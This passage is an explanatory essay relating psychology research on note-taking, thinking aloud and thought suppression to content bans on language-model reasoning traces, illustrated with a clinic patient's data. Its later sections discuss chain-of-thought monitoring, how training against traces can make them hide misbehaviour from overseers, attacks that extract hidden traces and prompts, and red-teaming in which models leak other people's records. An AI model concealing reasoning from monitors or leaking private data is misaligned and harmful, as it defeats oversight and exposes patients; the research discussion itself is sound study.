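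*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term as physical action that changes a task to reduce its mental demands, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. The review covers what leads people to offload and how it affects their thinking.

### Moves that make thinking easier

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, distinguish pragmatic actions, which bring a person physically closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which make thinking easier. An epistemic action does this by reducing how much the person has to remember, how many mental steps the task takes, or how likely a mistake is.

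They found epistemic actions in Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling pieces to fill rows. If players decided where a piece should go before turning it, a piece with four orientations would need 0 to 3 turns, or 1.5 on average, but players turned their pieces more than that. Some turned a piece before it was fully on the screen, which revealed its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They did so more often when the visible part could belong to several pieces. Before about 1% of drops, players moved the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count columns. Experts did this at an average height of about 20 squares, compared with 16 for their ordinary drops, and columns are harder to judge by eye from higher up.

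Kirsh and Maglio estimate that turning a Tetris piece by 90 degrees takes as little as 100 milliseconds with a key and 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the mind. The second figure comes from a pilot study with three players and is probably too high, because it seems to include the time to compare two shapes and press a button. In their graph for L-shaped pieces, a half turn adds at most 0.7 seconds to the response, so a quarter turn may add only about a third of a second. Choosing the key also takes perhaps 200 milliseconds, so players may save little time by turning the piece on the screen, though they would still avoid the effort of holding a rotated image in mind. Nobody played with the extra moves forbidden, so we know that players use such moves, but not how much worse they would do without them.

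### Writing down letters

Risko and Dunn (2015) had people listen to between two and ten letters, one per second, and then report them in order. In one condition people could write the letters down as they heard them, and in the other they had to rely on memory. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, repeated the experiment with 158 students.

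| Letters in the set | Correct when people could write | Correct from memory alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 91% | 92% |
| 6 | 85% | 35% |
| 8 | 80% | 7% |
| 10 | 68% | 1% |

(These scores seem to count a set as correct only if every letter was right, since most people can remember at least one or two letters out of ten.)

Forbidding notes made no difference with four letters but greatly lowered scores with eight. Everyone did the condition with writing first, so tiredness could have lowered scores in the second condition, when the students relied on memory. They also rated their motivation lower in that condition. But Morrison and Richmond, in *Offloading items from memory* (2020), varied the order and found much the same pattern in 114 people. Writing helped with six or more letters and made no difference with four, although Risko and Dunn had found a benefit with four. With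 two letters, people did slightly worse when they wrote. Only 39 people wrote down sets that short, so this result may not be reliable, but Morrison and Richmond suggest that writing takes some attention.

Chiappe and colleagues describe a model by Gilbert in which people weigh these costs and benefits. Keeping something in memory takes up room that other information could use, while writing it down takes time and effort. In simplified form, writing is worthwhile if

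(value of the information × gain in accuracy) + benefit of the freed memory > effort of writing

With four letters, the gain in accuracy is about zero, so writing them down helps only if the person can use the freed memory for something else. In an experiment by Storm and Stone (2015), people studied one list of words and then a second. They recalled more of the second list if they had been able to save the first on a computer, provided that the saving was reliable. A test with nothing else to remember, such as the letter task, doesn't measure this benefit.

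People don't always weigh the costs so carefully. Before the main test, Chiappe and colleagues gave half of the students easy practice with two to six letters and the other half hard practice with six to ten. After hard practice, students wrote down about half of the four-letter sets, compared with a quarter after easy practice, although writing did not make them more accurate at that length. 24% of the hard-practice group wrote on every trial, compared with 6% of the easy-practice group. *Get the unbalance right*, a paper on how earlier conditions influence offloading, also reports that people tend to offload more than necessary, especially if they could offload before.

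A student who writes down every set of letters needs the notes to remember ten letters but not four. Likewise, restating information in a reasoning trace could be useful on some problems and only a habit on others, even if the model does it equally often on both.

### Who gains most from notes

The evidence is mixed on whether people with a poor memory lose the most when they have to do without notes. Morrison and Richmond found that people gained about equally from writing information down, whatever their working memory capacity (their ability to keep information active while using it). Ball, Peper and colleagues (2022) found a difference in a task where people drag numbered circles to one edge of the screen but must remember to drag certain circles elsewhere. People with lower capacity did worse when they relied on memory, but not when they had to set reminders by moving the special circles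 closer to their targets in advance.

Richmond, Burnett and colleagues (*Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, 2024) gave the same 208 students both tasks under similar conditions to find out whether the tasks or the methods caused the disagreement. Students with lower capacity generally gained more from offloading, though in the letter task only with six or eight letters. They did not choose to offload more often than other students. The study probably exaggerates how much offloading helps, because the researchers left out 155 of the 363 people they tested, including 23 who had done worse when they had to offload than when they relied on memory.

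*Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) combines the results of many such experiments. Offloading made people's scores more alike, as one would expect if weaker performers gained more. Part of this narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since scores close to 100% can't differ much. The benefit was larger when people had to offload than when they could choose. When notes are optional, people take them on only some trials, so the average understates the benefit of using them. Similarly, if a model often ignores a ban, its average score can understate the effect of following it.

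### Gestures

Offloading can help even when, unlike note-taking, it leaves no record to read later. In *Explaining Math*, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2001) had people explain their solution to a math problem while keeping a list in mind, which consisted of letters for adults and words for children. Both groups remembered significantly more of the list when they gestured as they explained. The researchers suggest that gesturing made the explanation easier and left more capacity for remembering the list.

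Cook, Yip and Goldin-Meadow, in *Gestures, but not meaningless movements, lighten working memory load when explaining math*, tested whether moving the hands helps in some general way, such as by keeping people alert. They compared gestures that matched the explanation with meaningless movements and with no movement. People remembered more letters when they made matching gestures than when they made meaningless movements or didn't move. The meaningless movements were a control, like filler tokens in tests of language models.

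### When the original stays in view

In the letter task, the letters are gone as soon as people have heard them. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) studied a task in which the information stays available. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen by picking up blocks with the mouse and placing them in an empty area. They commonly looked at the same block in the pattern twice, once before picking up a matching block and once before putting it down, presumably to check the colour first and then the position. For a pattern of eight blocks, that makes about 16 looks.

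Participants could have managed with far fewer looks. Pelz, in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, points out that people can easily memorise several blocks at a time. They looked again because an eye movement takes less effort than remembering. Pelz concludes that people balance looking against remembering according to how much effort each takes.

In the first experiment of *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), 172 students copied 20 arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. They could switch between the original and their copy as often as they liked, but could never see both at once. For half of the students, the original appeared only after a two-second delay. At the end, all the students unexpectedly had to rebuild the arrangements from memory.

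| Average per arrangement | No delay | Two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Times the student opened the model | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Pictures placed correctly after the first look | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Time to finish, not counting the delays | 49 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Wrong pictures in the copy | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Pictures in the right place in the later memory test | 5.9 | 7.1 |

When looking back took longer, students memorised more at each look. This slowed them by about 12%, but they made hardly any more mistakes, and they remembered more afterwards. In a statistical analysis, looking back less often accounted for most of the improvement in memory, though students might also have used the two-second delay to rehearse what they had seen.

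In another experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues made some students look at the model more often. These students could place only one picture each time they opened it, so they had to open it at least 12 times. The others could copy as they liked and opened it fewer than four times on average. Half of each group knew that a memory test would follow. The table shows how many of the 12 pictures students later put in the right place.

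| | Test not announced | Test announced |
|---|---|---|
| Free to copy several pictures per look | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| One picture per look | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Students who had to look again for every picture remembered very little of the arrangement unless they were trying to learn it. Everyone had to copy the arrangement correctly before moving on, and these students were not significantly slower. They could copy just as well while storing almost nothing in their heads, as long as they could easily check the original.

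### Losing notes that one relied on

Making people store more in their heads can improve what they remember later. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* (2025), a review, reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who rely on memory alone.

People do worse when they lose access to stored information partly because they make less effort to learn what they expect to have in writing. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, let people save lists of words for a later test and then denied them access to the last list. Saving weakened memory for the words and for the relations between them, such as which ones named fruit. *Let it go*, a study of trusted reminders, cautions that people may also do worse because the loss surprises them, or because they had planned to remember with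 the reminder's help.

### Notes compared with a reasoning trace

A ban on copying Marsh's weight leaves the original in the prompt, so it resembles a rule against taking notes while the page stays open. The letter task is a poor guide here because people who can't write down a spoken letter have only their memory. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect* (Chen, Allen and Waterman, 2026) connects offloading with research on information that disappears before learners can process it properly. Notes help by preserving such information, but information in a prompt stays available without them.

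The closest human case is copying an arrangement of blocks, where people who can look at the original again don't need to store it. By analogy, a ban should do little harm when a language model only has to find a value and reproduce it, such as Marsh's name in the appointment letter. This fits the results of the two larger Qwen models that learned to keep most secrets out of their traces and still gave the right answers.

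However, looking back at a record helps a person more than attention helps a model. A nurse who checks the record again already knows the question and can interpret an old entry differently. When the question comes after the record, a model can reread the record with the question in mind only if the record is copied again, so a ban on copying could lower its accuracy even though the original is still in its context.

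The other human results carry over to different degrees:

| Result in people | Does it apply to a model under a ban? |
|---|---|
| Notes become necessary somewhere between four and six letters. | The threshold does not apply, because a model keeps a vector for every token in its prompt. The loss may still grow with the number of steps that the model has to do internally. |
| People memorise more when looking back takes longer. | Mostly not. Attention involves no waiting, and a model can't go back and memorise the prompt better. Looking back can still go wrong in a long record with many similar entries. |
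| People with lower capacity often gain more from notes. | Possibly. Weaker models make more mistakes in each internal step, but the human evidence is too mixed to add much support. |
| People keep writing things down when it no longer helps. | Yes, in the sense that frequent restatement does not prove that a model needs it. |
| Matching gestures help, while meaningless movements do not. | Only in part, since some recent models do benefit from meaningless filler. |
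| Storing more in the head improves later memory. | No. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so it learns nothing lasting from the extra effort. |
| People who expect a memory test can prepare for it. | Only if the rule comes before the record in the prompt. A rule that comes afterwards can't affect how the model has already processed the record. |
| Losing notes unexpectedly is worse than never having them. | Perhaps. A model trained to reason freely may do worse under a sudden ban than one trained under the ban, but weak memory of the prompt would not be the reason. |

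A ban looks worse in this comparison when the task is calculation, because intermediate results are not on the page. If a nurse may write nothing, Marsh's 68 kg is still there to read, but the nurse must hold the 1,020 mg in memory while working out the next step. Kirsh and Maglio mention that people doing arithmetic write down intermediate results to reduce the load on memory. A ban on Marsh's weight alone is like copying blocks without notes. A ban that also covers every number from which a reader could infer her weight is closer to the letter task, and the loss should grow with the length of the calculation.

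None of these experiments compared people with and without notes while the original stayed in view, but that comparison would be easy to make. People could calculate doses from an open record under one of three rules: write anything, write only results that are not in the record, or write nothing. If the first two groups did equally well and the third did worse, then notes would help by storing new results, and copying from the record would be just a habit. If the second group also did worse than the first, and the gap grew with longer records, then copying would help people keep track of the right facts even with the record open.

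## Does restricting what people say while thinking change how well they think?

A nurse who works out a patient's dose aloud has no notes to check afterwards. If speaking still changes how well people reason, then putting thoughts into words matters even when it leaves no record. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to voice their thoughts, explain them, or repeat meaningless words so that they can't talk to themselves. They have also told people not to think about particular things.

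### Thinking aloud

A verbal protocol is a record of what a person says while solving a problem aloud. Many psychologists distrusted such records, partly because talking might change the thinking it was supposed to reveal. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, responded with a theory of where the words come from. They assume that short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, with room for perhaps four familiar items, and that people thinking aloud say some of what it holds. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might hold the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765.

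The theory distinguishes three levels of speaking, according to what a person has to do before saying something:

| Level | What happens before the person speaks | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because the thought is already in words | Saying "315" while multiplying | None |
| 2 | The person translates the thought into words | Describing a shape | Slower work, but the same line of thought |
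| 3 | The person filters thoughts, explains them or works out something extra | Reporting only traffic hazards while driving | The line of thought may change |

A study by Karpf (1973) fits the prediction for Level 2. People had to work out which feature distinguished pairs of letters that varied in size, colour and other respects. Those who thought aloud solved as many problems as those who worked silently but took about 50% longer.

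Asking people to explain their choices has a larger effect. In an experiment by Gagné and Smith (1962), people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey (1971) then had some people state their reasons aloud and others state them silently. Both groups did equally well and needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, so the benefit came from thinking of a reason rather than saying it aloud.

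Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend practising thinking aloud on simple tasks first, because people tend to explain themselves to a listener. A person who thinks aloud without explaining while multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". These fragments are hard to follow and leave out much of the calculation, but the person doesn't need them to be complete.

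A nurse who had to think aloud without mentioning Marsh's weight would be speaking at Level 3, because the nurse would have to check each thought before voicing it. But the theory doesn't clearly predict a large loss in performance. Ericsson and Simon expect the strongest effects when people have to report something they would not otherwise have attended to, and the nurse is already attending to the weight. The added work is checking each thought, which resembles the effort of obeying a rule in the tests on language models.

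Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies that compared speaking with silent work. Merely thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), while explaining improved it. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, mention one exception. Older adults who thought aloud during Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on average. Younger adults did not, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

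An average effect near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. Ball and Stevens (2009), in *Evidence for a Verbally-Based Analytic Component to Insight Problem Solving*, gave 30 people word puzzles such as finding a word that goes with "apple", "family" and "house" (the answer is "tree"). Each person solved some puzzles silently, some while thinking aloud, and some while repeatedly counting from 1 to 6.

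| Correct answers out of 12 | Silent | Thinking aloud | Counting aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | 10.33 | 8.73 | 8.13 |
| Hard puzzles | 8.37 | 9.97 | 7.00 |

Thinking aloud lowered people's scores on one type of puzzle by 1.6 and raised them on the other by the same amount, so the average across easy and hard puzzles was 9.35 whether they spoke or stayed silent. Oddly, people who spoke did better on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones. They were also asked to mention their tactics, which goes beyond voicing their thoughts.

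### Problems that need a sudden insight

Some psychologists argue that talking makes it harder to solve insight problems, in which the obvious approach fails and the solution tends to come suddenly. For example, a father dies in a car accident, and the doctor who sees his injured son says, "This child is my son!" The solver has to realise that the doctor is the boy's mother. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) suggest in *Thoughts Beyond Words* that people find such solutions by searching memory in a way they can't put into words, and that talking draws their attention away from this search and towards the parts of the problem they can describe.

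In the first experiment, people worked on a problem for two minutes and then spent 90 seconds either writing down how they had been trying to solve it or doing a crossword. Those who wrote solved 35.6% of the problems, compared with 45.8% for those who did the crossword. A second experiment added people who worked without a break, to check whether the crossword had helped by giving people a rest. People who worked without a break solved 51.2%, compared with 47.5% after the crossword and 37.3% after writing, so the writing had made people worse at solving the problems.

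In the first experiment, about 6 of the 10 points separating the groups appeared before anyone wrote anything. People knew from the start that they would have to describe their strategies, which may have changed how they worked. The early difference was not statistically significant on its own, but it raises the possibility that a rule can affect thinking before it takes effect.

Schooler and colleagues then had people think aloud while solving problems. In one experiment, thinking aloud lowered the share of insight problems solved by 35 percentage points and the share of ordinary problems by less than 2. When the researchers also warned people that they might be stuck in a wrong approach, thinking aloud lowered performance on both kinds, by 22 and 29 points. The researchers suspect that the warning made people search for hidden tricks in the ordinary problems too.

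Other researchers doubt that insight caused these losses. Schooler's group had asked people to say "anything you read, questions you ask yourself and so forth". Ericsson and Simon objected that this wording differed from standard instructions and may have prompted people to reread the problem, which could have strengthened their first, mistaken interpretation. Ericsson (2002) likewise contrasts freely expressing thoughts with procedures that prescribe what people verbalise.

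The problems themselves may also have been responsible. At least two of the three insight problems required people to picture objects in space, whereas the ordinary ones were mostly verbal. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving* (2010), separated the two factors by giving 80 students 32 problems, eight each of spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial ordinary and verbal ordinary. Half of the students thought aloud. The table shows the number of problems on which those students did worse than the silent ones.

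| Comparison | Problems on which speakers did worse |
|---|---|
| Insight problems | 9 of 16 |
| Ordinary problems | 8 of 16 |
| Spatial problems | 14 of 16 |
| Verbal problems | 3 of 16 |

Speaking did not particularly harm insight, but it somewhat impaired spatial problem solving, perhaps because it encouraged people to replace mental pictures with words. Most differences on individual problems were small.

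Fleck and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Verbal Protocols in the Study of Insight*, also did not find that thinking aloud hurt performance. They trained 45 students to think aloud and compared them with 22 who worked silently. The two groups did about equally well on all three insight problems, including a coin puzzle that Schooler's group had used.

A more recent experiment seems to revive the original claim. In *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) gave each of 120 students one of two problems. The insight problem was to make a deer drawn with five lines face another way by moving one line. The non-insight problem was to replace letters with numbers to make a sum correct.

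| Problem | Solved in silence | Solved while speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Deer (insight) | 57% | 13% |
| Letters and numbers (ordinary) | 30% | 80% |

These effects are very large, but the insight problem is again spatial, unlike the ordinary one. The students who spoke also had to explain their procedure, which should help with a step-by-step problem according to Ericsson and Simon's theory, so the rise from 30% to 80% is not surprising. With only one problem of each kind, the experiment can't show whether insight, spatial imagery or something peculiar to the deer problem caused the loss.

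These results leave the claim about insight unproven. They are better evidence that the instructions matter, since asking people to voice their thoughts can have quite different effects from asking them to explain those thoughts. A rule telling a language model to reason "carefully, without personal data" likewise combines two instructions, and the first could raise accuracy enough to hide a loss from the second.

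### Preventing inner speech

Articulatory suppression is a closer human comparison for a ban on restatement than thinking aloud, which adds words instead of removing them. In articulatory suppression, people repeat a syllable, a word or a short count aloud throughout a task. This occupies the speech system, so they can't easily talk to themselves.

Repeating words is also distracting, so a good experiment includes an equally demanding task without words. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* (2013) illustrates this with a study of Russian speakers, whose language has separate basic words for light and dark blue. They told two blues apart more easily when the colours had different names. Doing a verbal task at the same time removed this advantage, but doing a non-verbal one did not, which suggests that the names helped them while they compared the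 colours.

Studies that block inner speech can overstate its role if they don't compare the result with a non-verbal task. Ball and Stevens found that counting aloud lowered scores on both easy and hard puzzles, but they had no such comparison. Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin (2023), in *Insight problem solving is not that special*, had people solve problems while reciting numbers or while repeatedly typing them. On ordinary verbal problems, reciting reduced performance by 29% and typing reduced it by 24%. The two did not differ significantly, so most of the loss probably came from doing two things at once. Neither task significantly affected performance on verbal insight problems or on spatial problems, whether ordinary or insight.

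Even a well-matched control may not isolate language completely. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* (2019) points out that talking on the phone can impair driving as badly as being drunk, although driving involves little language. The method also varies a lot between laboratories, as *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) notes, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers who test content bans face the same difficulty when they choose a ban on irrelevant content as a control.

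Task-switching experiments give stronger evidence that inner speech helps people think. People usually take longer when they alternate between two tasks, such as adding and subtracting, than when they repeat one. The extra time is called the switch cost. Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, report that articulatory suppression "dramatically increases switch costs". A likely reason is that people use inner speech to remind themselves what comes next ("now subtract").

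Other experiments support this explanation. Suppression raised the switch cost more than tapping did when nothing on display showed people which task to do, but it made no difference when a cue showed them the task. People apparently needed the words only when they had to keep track of something they couldn't see.

*Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* left people free to talk to themselves while they switched between mathematical tasks. The researchers measured electrical activity in the muscles of the larynx, which can reveal silent speech. Inner speech was more common when people had to direct the switching themselves. This method avoids the distraction of a second task, but frequent inner speech doesn't prove that people need it.

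Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023) reviewed 101 studies that used verbal interference. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things with familiar names, remind themselves what they are doing, and hold information in tasks such as mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps people judge what others think or reason about visual details that are hard to name. Suppressing inner speech can also improve performance. Macchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Linden Ball and others (2015) in which people solved more spatial insight problems while repeating numbers than while working silently.

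The contrast between tasks with and without a cue is the useful part of this research for the clinic. Marsh's weight stays in the prompt, like a cue that remains on display, but an intermediate result isn't there to look back at. As with notes, the human evidence gives more reason to expect a loss from banning the result than from banning the weight.

### Telling people not to think of something

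A rule can also make people think of what it forbids. Wegner and colleagues (1987) asked people to say whatever came to mind for five minutes, but to try not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell if they did. On average, people thought of one more than once a minute. When later told to think of white bears, they did so more often than people who had been told to from the start. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) combined 28 controlled studies of thought suppression and found a small to moderate rebound of this kind. They did not find that people generally think of the forbidden thing more often while still trying to avoid it.

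Wegner later explained such failures with ironic process theory, in which suppressing a thought involves two mental processes. One deliberately looks for something else to think about. The other checks in the background for the forbidden thought, which keeps it ready to return. The deliberate search takes effort, so it weakens when a person is tired or busy, and the background check can then bring the thought to mind.

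Green and colleagues refer to this theory when they compare models' recall of private data to trying not to think of a pink elephant. The resemblance is mostly superficial. When a model in their test recalled a user's age, the request had just mentioned age and the profile in the prompt included it, so the model could produce the number through ordinary attention, without a background process checking for forbidden thoughts. A person asked "How old is she?" would probably also think of the answer, whether or not anyone had forbidden it.

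To show a white-bear effect, researchers would first have to show that the ban makes models mention the item more often. Green's group had no runs without the ban, so their results can't show this.

Researchers could test the comparison by giving a model the same dose calculation with four prompts:

| Addition to the prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | How often the model writes the weight anyway |
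| "The record includes the patient's weight." | The effect of naming the item |
| "Do not write the patient's weight." | The effect of naming and forbidding it |
| "Do not write any personal details." | The effect of forbidding it without naming it |

If the sentence that only mentions the weight increased restatement as much as the one that forbids it, naming the weight would be enough to explain the increase. If the explicit ban increased restatement more than the mention did, the prohibition would also contribute, though this wouldn't prove that the model has a monitoring process like the one in Wegner's theory. If both bans reduced restatement, any remaining restatements would reflect incomplete obedience rather than a white-bear effect.

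Whatever the mechanism, a developer who lists every forbidden item in the prompt might make some of them more likely to appear, and a general rule or a filter could then work better. But Wegner's experiment counted unwanted thoughts and did not measure how well people did another task, so it provides no estimate of any loss of capability.

Forbidding a thought also differs from forbidding a word. Wegner asked people not to think of the bear at all, whereas the clinic only asks the model not to write Marsh's weight. The model may still use the number internally. A person under a similar rule could think "68 kg" and say "her current weight".

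### Why speech is not a reasoning trace

In Ericsson and Simon's theory, speech is an output of thinking. A person's next thought depends on the problem and on what is already in mind, and the spoken words report part of that:

next thought = f(problem, current thoughts)

speech = g(current thoughts)

If the nurse stops talking, the second line disappears but the first stays the same. This is why thinking aloud can leave performance unchanged, and why people can usually go back to thinking silently without doing worse. The equations are a simplification, because people do hear themselves, and explaining a thought can produce new ones.

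A language model's reasoning trace, by contrast, serves as working memory as well as a report. Everything the model has written is part of the input to the next step, so a ban that changes one token changes the input to every later step.

Across 94 studies, thinking aloud had a near-zero average effect, but those studies compared people who spoke with people who could still think the same thoughts in silence. A model that may not write an intermediate result can't think silently at unlimited length. It has only the computation it can fit between one token and the next, so the near-zero average isn't evidence that a content ban will be harmless.

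The difference also doesn't prove that a ban will do harm. The trace is an input at every step, but later steps don't necessarily depend on every part of it. For example, when a model copies "68 kg" from a short prompt that it can already search well, the copy may add as little as the nurse's spoken words do.

Human writing is a closer parallel to a model's reasoning than speech is, because people can reread what they wrote. Ericsson and Simon mention that many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to develop their ideas, since it lets them criticise and refine their thoughts. Restricting what they write in one draft could therefore change the next draft, even if restricting what they say aloud while writing would not.

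## Should developers restrict the reasoning or restrict who can see it?

The clinic could stop its model from writing Helen Marsh's details in the trace, or it could let the model write anything and control who reads the trace. Controlling access does not reduce the model's capability, because the model reasons as it would without a rule. People disagree about whether a developer can keep a trace from the wrong readers, and about what else might change when a developer trains a model to leave things out.

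### The case for restricting the reasoning

Reasoning traces can reach people who weren't meant to see them. Green and colleagues searched final answers for phrases that typically open a reasoning trace, and found that models had continued reasoning in 5.55% of their answers, with a rate of 26.4% for the worst model. They also compared an attack that extracts the trace with a similar one that extracts the instructions in the prompt. In 24.7% of cases, the trace contained at least one private detail that the extracted prompt did not.

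A reasoning trace can also stay in a conversation after the data it came from is gone. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* tested this by removing another person's record from the prompt but keeping the model's earlier reasoning. The user then asked what the model had found. When the earlier trace contained protected data, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated some of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, and Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, did so in 2 of 22. The other models almost never did.

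Das and colleagues also worry about company insiders who can read logs. They object to redaction by a second program because that program receives the unredacted trace, so the risk only moves to the second program. If the model never writes Marsh's weight, neither the log nor the redaction program can expose it. Puerto and colleagues encourage developers of reasoning models to include rules about the trace in their own, much larger training runs.

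This argument is stronger for stored traces than for live conversations. Banning Marsh's record from the trace leaves it in the prompt, which an attacker may be able to extract instead. A clean trace would not prevent most leaks in answers either. When Green and colleagues examined 100 answers that contained private data, reasoning had spilled into the answer in only 9.4% of cases. The most common cause, at 39.8%, was the model misjudging what the situation called for.

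### The case for leaving the reasoning alone

OpenAI took the opposite position when it released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model needs "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so the company could not train the trace to follow its policies or users' preferences. It also did not want users to see unfiltered reasoning, so it hid the trace and showed a summary. The decision to hide the trace was partly commercial, since OpenAI's reasons included user experience and competitive advantage.

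The main argument for this position is that penalising content in the trace during training can make the trace less informative to the people who check it. This matters for oversight because, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out, reading a trace can reveal misbehaviour that actions and answers do not. The two sides therefore disagree about whether models should get better at controlling their traces. Puerto and colleagues want to train this ability, while OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats its absence as reassuring.

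Puerto and colleagues reply that private data are a special case. A program can search a trace for a known string with "absolute precision", so they think the model cannot hide a violation. This is largely right for a password, because a rough description of a password won't open an account, but it is much less convincing for health data. A search for "68 kg", and any penalty based on that search, would miss "three kilos less than in May", which reveals Marsh's weight to anyone who knows that she weighed 71 kg then.

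Inference is a harder problem, because a text can reveal a fact without containing any version of it. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* tested this with questions such as how many years apart the user and another person were born. The researcher asked each question about two versions of a record that differed in one field, so a model could get both right only by using the record or a lucky guess. Qwen3 8B got both right in 19% of pairs without reasoning and 75% with it. The answers contained no name, date or number from the record that a string search could have caught.

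Even a refusal can give something away. When asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. If half of all patients had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability for a particular patient from 50% to 75%:

0.75 × 0.5 ÷ (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

Exact matching can show that a model avoided banned strings, but not that the underlying fact stays private in the trace or the answer.

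### What the large developers do now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' raw reasoning. The companies return it to business customers in encrypted form, as Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues describe in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The customer sends it back with the next request so the model can continue from it.

According to its current guide for programmers, OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning on request, but not the reasoning itself. Its GPT-5.6 models also use reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, though a customer can limit them to reasoning from the current turn. From GPT-6.2 on, the service discards a piece of reasoning if the customer has edited the text before it, so if the clinic redacts Marsh's details from an old message, it also loses the reasoning that followed.

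Storage depends on the contract. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible customers can have the company keep no prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI warns in its documentation that some features may still store data.

In 2026, after disclosing that it had accidentally graded some reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, including for GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI said that it still aims to avoid doing so. Its analysis found no clear sign that the traces had become less useful for oversight, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude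 Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Hidden reasoning also makes it hard for customers to impose a ban of their own. The clinic could ask one of these models to leave Marsh's weight out of its trace, but it could not read the trace to check. Without knowing how often the model complied, the clinic also could not measure how much the ban reduced the model's capability.

### Alternatives to a ban

A developer or customer who leaves the reasoning unrestricted can protect the data in other ways.

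| Measure | What it protects | What stays exposed | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing data from the input | The removed details, at every later stage | Details that the software misses, and indirect clues | The model can't use the removed values |
| Redacting stored traces | Logs, against later readers | The trace before redaction, and anything the detector misses | Some checking by people |
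| Deleting traces | The whole trace, from then on | The trace until deletion, and any copies | Nobody can look up how an error arose, and later turns can't build on the reasoning |
| Showing only summaries | Most of the trace, against users | The stored trace, and any details in the summary | Users can't check the full reasoning |
| Encryption | Traces in transit and in storage, against people without the key | The trace wherever the model runs | Customers can't inspect or redact it |
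| Local processing | All the data, against outside companies | Local logs, and answers to local users | Hardware, and a narrower choice of models |

Redacting a stored trace can't make the answer worse, whereas redacting it just before the model answers, as Green's and Puerto's groups did, can. Their redaction did protect the data well, giving Qwen 3 8B a combined privacy score of 99.85 out of 100 for traces and answers on the password test, compared with 85.11 for the training method. But the researchers were searching for secrets they already knew. The clinic knows what is in the fields of Marsh's record, but not everything a doctor may have typed into the notes. Das and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based detection is incomplete and needs human checking.

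Panfilov and colleagues found that the hidden traces were roughly five times as long as the summaries. This loss of text is one reason some customers dislike summaries. Willison, a software developer, wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that hiding key details of how a model had handled a prompt felt like "a big step backwards". A summary can also repeat the one sensitive detail, such as a patient's weight, so it needs its own privacy check.

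Encryption protects reasoning only if the system around it is secure. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered encrypted traces from models by all three companies, which have since fixed the weakness. Encryption can also create a false sense of safety, because people who share a log can't redact text they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues advise them to remove the encrypted reasoning before sharing.

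Running a model locally keeps records away from outside companies, but the model can still reveal them to other patients who use the clinic's website. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* tested open models that a hospital could run itself, using requests designed to draw out other people's records. Apertus 8B exposed protected data in 69% of its replies without reasoning and 87% with reasoning, counting both traces and answers. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only in the traces.

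A local model may also be less capable. In the PAPILLON study, the small model on the user's own computer gave good enough answers less often than GPT-4o-mini. A clinic that switched to a local model to avoid a content ban could lose as much accuracy as it would have under the ban. Larger open models would narrow this gap, but they need more expensive hardware.

### Three cases

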